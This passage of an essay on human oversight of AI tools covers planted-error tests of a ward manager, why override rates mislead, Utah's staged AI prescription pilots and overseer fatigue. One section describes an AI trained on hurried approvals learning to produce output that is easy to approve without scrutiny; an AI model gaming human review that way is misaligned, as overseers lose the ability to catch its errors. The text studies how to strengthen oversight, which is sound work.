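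The log can protect the nurses, but it can also hurt the manager because it will show every question she decided not to act on. The rule that she has no duty to act on these questions helps her only if the panel follows it.

### Planting errors

The most direct test of oversight is to mix deliberately wrong advice into the tool's output and count how much the manager catches. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls these items "canaries" and suggests that a missed one could prompt a break, a change of task or retraining.

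Suppose she catches 40 of 50 planted errors. Her catch rate in the test is 80 per cent, but 50 items are too few to pin down her true rate. If *p* is the share caught, *n* the number planted and *z* = 1.96, a standard 95 per cent interval (the Wilson interval) is

[*p* + *z*² ÷ 2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ 4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*).

This gives about 67 to 89 per cent, so she might miss anywhere from one in nine to one in three pieces of bad advice. If she caught 160 of 200, the interval would narrow to about 74 to 85 per cent. The test must also include sound advice, because a manager who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

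The result depends heavily on which errors the hospital plants. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI's ratings of teaching videos and had experts check the ratings. The experts caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and wrongly doubted 10 per cent of the correct ratings. They caught 29 per cent of errors that were off by two points and 55 per cent of those off by four. A supplier could therefore inflate the figure by planting large errors.

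Omissions may be the hardest errors to notice. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems look for them. The best system found 71, and together they found 93. The seven they all missed were deletions. Litvak tested only software, did not count false alarms, and does not know how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. Still, a hospital should plant some omissions, such as a proposed roster with no warning that a night shift lacks a qualified nurse.

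The hospital seldom knows whether a relationship is strained, but it does know who worked on 14 March. It can plant a question that cites a shift swap that never happened and see whether the manager checks the records, though this is only part of judging a relationship. The planted questions should not name real colleagues, because suspicion about two nurses can linger after the hospital explains that it was a test. Invented nurses avoid that harm, but the manager then can't use what she knows about her own staff. She also knows that she is being tested and will probably be more careful than usual.

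*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a proposed procedure for checking judgement in science, addresses part of this problem by comparing two conditions. In one, people just do the task, and in the other they know they are looking for errors. If the manager catches far more errors when she knows to look for them, she has the skill but not the time or the habit. The procedure also records how long people took and what material they could consult. It would need to be validated separately with clinical cases for use in patient care.

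### Why override rates mislead

Many organisations would rather count how often people reject the tool's advice, because the log already contains that figure. But the override rate mixes three quantities. If *w* is the share of advice that is wrong, *c* the share of wrong advice she rejects and *f* the share of sound advice she rejects, then

override rate = *w* × *c* + (1 − *w*) × *f*.

The table shows what can happen with 100 flags.

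| | Wrong flags rejected | Sound flags rejected | Override rate | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful manager | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 45% | 85 |
| Less careful manager, same tool | 25 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 45% | 55 |
| Careful manager, better tool | 8 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 17% | 89 |

The first two managers have the same override rate, although one of them is nearly guessing. The careful manager's rate falls from 45 to 17 per cent when the tool improves, and a director who saw only that figure might think the manager had stopped paying attention.

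The experts in *EduPanel* revised 17 per cent of their ratings when the AI was right and 21 per cent when it was wrong. Their stated agreement with the AI was a much better indicator of whether it was right than their revisions were. People can evidently doubt a machine's answer without changing their own, so a test should record both the manager's opinion of the advice and her response to it.

A planted-error test can help estimate how many of the AI's real flags are wrong from how often the manager overrides them. If she rejects 80 per cent of wrong advice and 10 per cent of sound advice in the test, an override rate of 45 per cent on real flags implies that about half of them are wrong. Uncertainty in the 80 per cent figure alone means the share could be anywhere from 44 to 61 per cent. The estimate also assumes that she treats real flags as she treats planted ones, which is doubtful for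 flags about relationships.

The hospital should also measure how long she spends on each question, how often she looks up the listed shifts and how many problems she finds that the tool missed. It should count how many objections from nurses succeed, and check whether the questions concern some groups of nurses more often than others.

### Widening authority in stages

Test results matter most when an organisation has to decide whether to give an AI more authority. Utah is running pilots that give AI some authority over prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot by Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne treatments under three stages of physician review. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the AI treats only adults whose acne is not severe and can choose only from preapproved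 topical treatments. Two earlier Utah pilots, by Doctronic and Legion Health, cover prescription renewals.

| Company | What the AI may do | Physician approves each case first | Physician reviews each case afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla | Issue first prescriptions for acne | First 100 patients | A second stage covering 500 patients | Weekly sample |
| Doctronic | Renew nearly 200 common medicines | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
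| Legion | Renew some psychiatric medicines | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample |

While a physician approves every prescription, the AI is an advisory tool. It starts to act when physicians review prescriptions only after they are issued, so that change needs the strongest evidence. The number of patients treated is a poor reason to make the change. If physicians found no serious error in the first 100 cases, the true serious-error rate could still be about 3 per cent, since the 95 per cent upper confidence limit after *n* cases without a serious error is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. After 500 such cases, the limit is 0.6 per cent.

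Doctronic's agreement names benchmarks, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but gives no minimum rate. Legion's benchmarks are stricter. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with the AI in more than 98 per cent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000. The first threshold allows at most four disagreements, so an AI with a true agreement rate of only 97 per cent would still pass it about one time in eight.

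Agreement between physicians and the AI is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a physician who approves everything unread agrees every time. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its AI's recommendations, but we can't tell from that figure alone whether they were checking them. To test this, some physicians should choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, and others should receive planted errors, with a colleague ready to stop any wrong prescription they approve. The severity of disagreements matters as well as their number. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a progress report written about three months after that pilot began, rates the disagreements it covers as minor-to-moderate risk at most. By then, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and physicians were still approving every renewal.

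A reasonable rule for moving on would require few disagreements with physicians who judged independently, a low upper limit on the rate of serious errors, and a high catch rate for planted errors, with the threshold for each fixed in advance. One serious error, a new version of the model or a rise in disagreements should be enough to move back, since returning to advance approval requires only more of physicians' time. The weekly sample may be slow to reveal problems. If it contained 20 prescriptions and the rate of serious errors rose to 2 per cent, each week's sample would have only a one-in-three chance of including one.

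In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. Officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because a physician was still reviewing every refill. They said that the AI must show consistent safety before physicians could review refills afterwards instead. This addresses the board's concerns about the present stage better than its concerns about later ones. The advocacy group Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Drug Topics (2026) reports that a Doctronic physician will still appear as the prescriber when the AI decides alone, and that the company accepts that it and its physicians are liable. This arrangement could create a moral crumple zone by contract, because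 a physician could have to answer for a decision he never saw.

### Why the ward may have to stay at the beginning

The case for later stages depends on features of prescribing that decisions about colleagues lack, such as being able to correct a mistake after it has taken effect. For example, a physician who finds a mistake the next day can tell the patient to stop using a cream. A senior nurse who finds that two colleagues should not have been separated can restore their original shifts but cannot restore the trust between them.

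The ward also has too few cases. If the tool flags 40 pairs a year, the ward will need two and a half years for a first stage of 100 cases and another twelve and a half for a second stage of 500. By then many of the nurses will have left and the supplier will have replaced the software. Ten wards could pool their results and finish both stages in 18 months, but they still couldn't tell which separations were right, because nobody sees how a separated pair would have got on together. Without a manager's judgement on each case, the decision would probably also count as fully automated in law.

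The AI could be given more authority over some functions, such as blocking rosters that break a rest rule, but success there should not count towards giving it authority over relationships. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* quotes the law professor Michelle Mello, who considers most medicines in Doctronic's pilot low-risk but warns of "scope creep", in which approval for one use of AI quickly leads to many others. The role statement's expiry date makes scope creep harder, since someone has to renew each permission deliberately.

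### Changing authority from moment to moment

Stages change an AI's authority over months. Some researchers want it to change within minutes, as conditions do. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulate an officer and an AI judging whether a cyberattack's expected harm to civilians is proportionate to its military value. In their model, the AI's authority *U* changes at the rate

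0.45 × *T* + 0.35 × *S* − 0.25 × σ,

where *T* is the officer's trust in the AI, *S* is how far the two share a picture of the situation, and σ is uncertainty about the environment. At the start *T* is 0.40, *S* is 0.25 and σ is 0.35, so authority grows at a rate of 0.18.

The formula is meant to withdraw authority when uncertainty rises, but with these weights it often wouldn't. Even if σ jumped to 1, authority would keep growing slowly, at a rate of about 0.02. In the simulation, authority fell only after trust had collapsed, and then it fell so abruptly that the plan's military value turned negative. A formula based on trust also risks giving a machine more authority than its ability justifies, because people's trust is often less closely tied to the AI's performance than it is in the model.

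Legion's AI uses a simpler method, handing the case to a clinician if it detects signs of suicidality, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks. Rules like these miss dangers that nobody listed, but they let everyone know beforehand who will be in charge. Mitchell and colleagues propose, but do not test, software that monitors the overseer for signs of fatigue and adjusts how it interacts with her.

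Fixed triggers suit the ward best. The tool never needs more authority during a shift, but it can produce less. For example, it could hold back questions about pairs in the hour before a shift change, or stop sending new questions while three are waiting. Outside emergencies such as an unstaffed night shift, automatic changes should only reduce what the tool does, because a tired manager can't be expected to supervise a tool that has just gained authority.

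### What overseers need

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who mostly approve a machine's work lose the skill and attention they need to correct it. They also describe a feedback loop in which a developer trains an AI on people's approvals, a tired person's quick approval counts as success, and the AI learns to produce output that is easy to approve without scrutiny. A hospital can break this loop by forbidding the supplier to treat the manager's acceptances as proof that the tool was right.

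Some of their remedies are for developers, and others are for the organisations that use the AI. Developers can have the overseer record her view first, ask her at important moments what evidence would change her mind, and limit what needs her approval. Organisations can schedule breaks, rotate the work, have people practise without the AI and stop rewarding speed. They should also avoid giving oversight to someone who benefits from approving the output. This is difficult on a ward, because the manager who must question the roster also wants it finished more than anyone else does.

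The paper recommends monitoring the overseer too. If her review times fall while her approval rate stays steady, she may have stopped looking closely. The same may be true if she doesn't ask for more information when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues concede that this is workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to whatever the organisation measures. For example, a hospital manager judged by review time could leave a review open on her screen while she did something else. The data should go to the overseer first, as a private warning, and should not be used in her appraisal.

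Their argument is about AI agents that carry out long series of actions. They answer the objection that people will adapt to these agents, as they did to search engines, by pointing out that an agent's user must authorise actions, while a searcher only evaluates results. This answer is weaker for advisory tools, because a manager reading one question about two nurses is closer to the searcher.

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, the legal scholar Isabella Banks (2026) argues that, because expertise arises from dealings between people, the quality of oversight depends on relationships among the professionals who use an AI, between them and its developers, and between them and the people their decisions affect. She criticises the assumption that oversight depends mainly on how one person interacts with one machine. An AI that appears certain may give professionals less reason to consult each other,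 and they may grow less tolerant of criticism. Developers need to study how people work in practice as well as interview individual experts.

Under Banks's approach, the ward manager would discuss doubtful questions with her deputy, the supplier's engineers would watch a few handovers, and nurses could explain their own records. Mitchell and colleagues would change the manager's screen and timetable. The hospital could do both, but they would take up the same staff hours. If it has to choose, conversations with the nurses should come first, because they give the manager evidence that the tool lacks and give the nurses a chance to object. The benefit of consulting colleagues is less certain, because a second crew member did not reduce automation bias in the simulated flights.

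### What people have tested, and what it costs

Most of this advice goes further than the evidence supports. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of interfaces for overseers, notes that experiments are typically short and done in the laboratory, and often aren't about oversight specifically. The study builds on a proposal that oversight work should be stimulating and tolerable, develop mastery, allow autonomy and connect people.

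| Recommendation | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Recording a view before seeing the advice | Tested, with mixed results for catching errors |
| Planting errors | Used to measure detection in other fields; untested as a way of keeping ward managers alert |
| Breaks, rotation and practice without the AI | Proposed for overseers of AI agents, drawing on research into other work |
| Watching whether overseers ask for more evidence | Only proposed |
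| Widening authority in stages | On trial for prescriptions in Utah; untested for decisions about colleagues |
| Adjusting authority continuously by formula | Simulated only |
| Strengthening relationships around the AI | Argued from sociology, not tested as a remedy |
| The ward's role statement | Only proposed |

The ward can estimate how much time this will take before it starts. Suppose the manager spends five minutes a week recording her views of ten pairs, five minutes checking the shifts behind each of five questions, and two minutes logging each question. If she considers changing shifts in two cases and talks to both nurses in each case for ten minutes apiece, the weekly total is 80 minutes. With the original forty flags, checking the shifts alone would take over three hours. A test with 50 wrong and 150 sound pieces of advice, at two minutes each, takes nearly seven hours. Running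 it twice a year adds an average of about 15 minutes a week.

An hour and a half a week is a lot for a ward manager. If she can't spare it, the hospital should lower the limit on questions about pairs, or stop allowing them, before it drops the checks. The staffing warnings and draft rosters would still save her time, and she could spend some of that time with the nurses.
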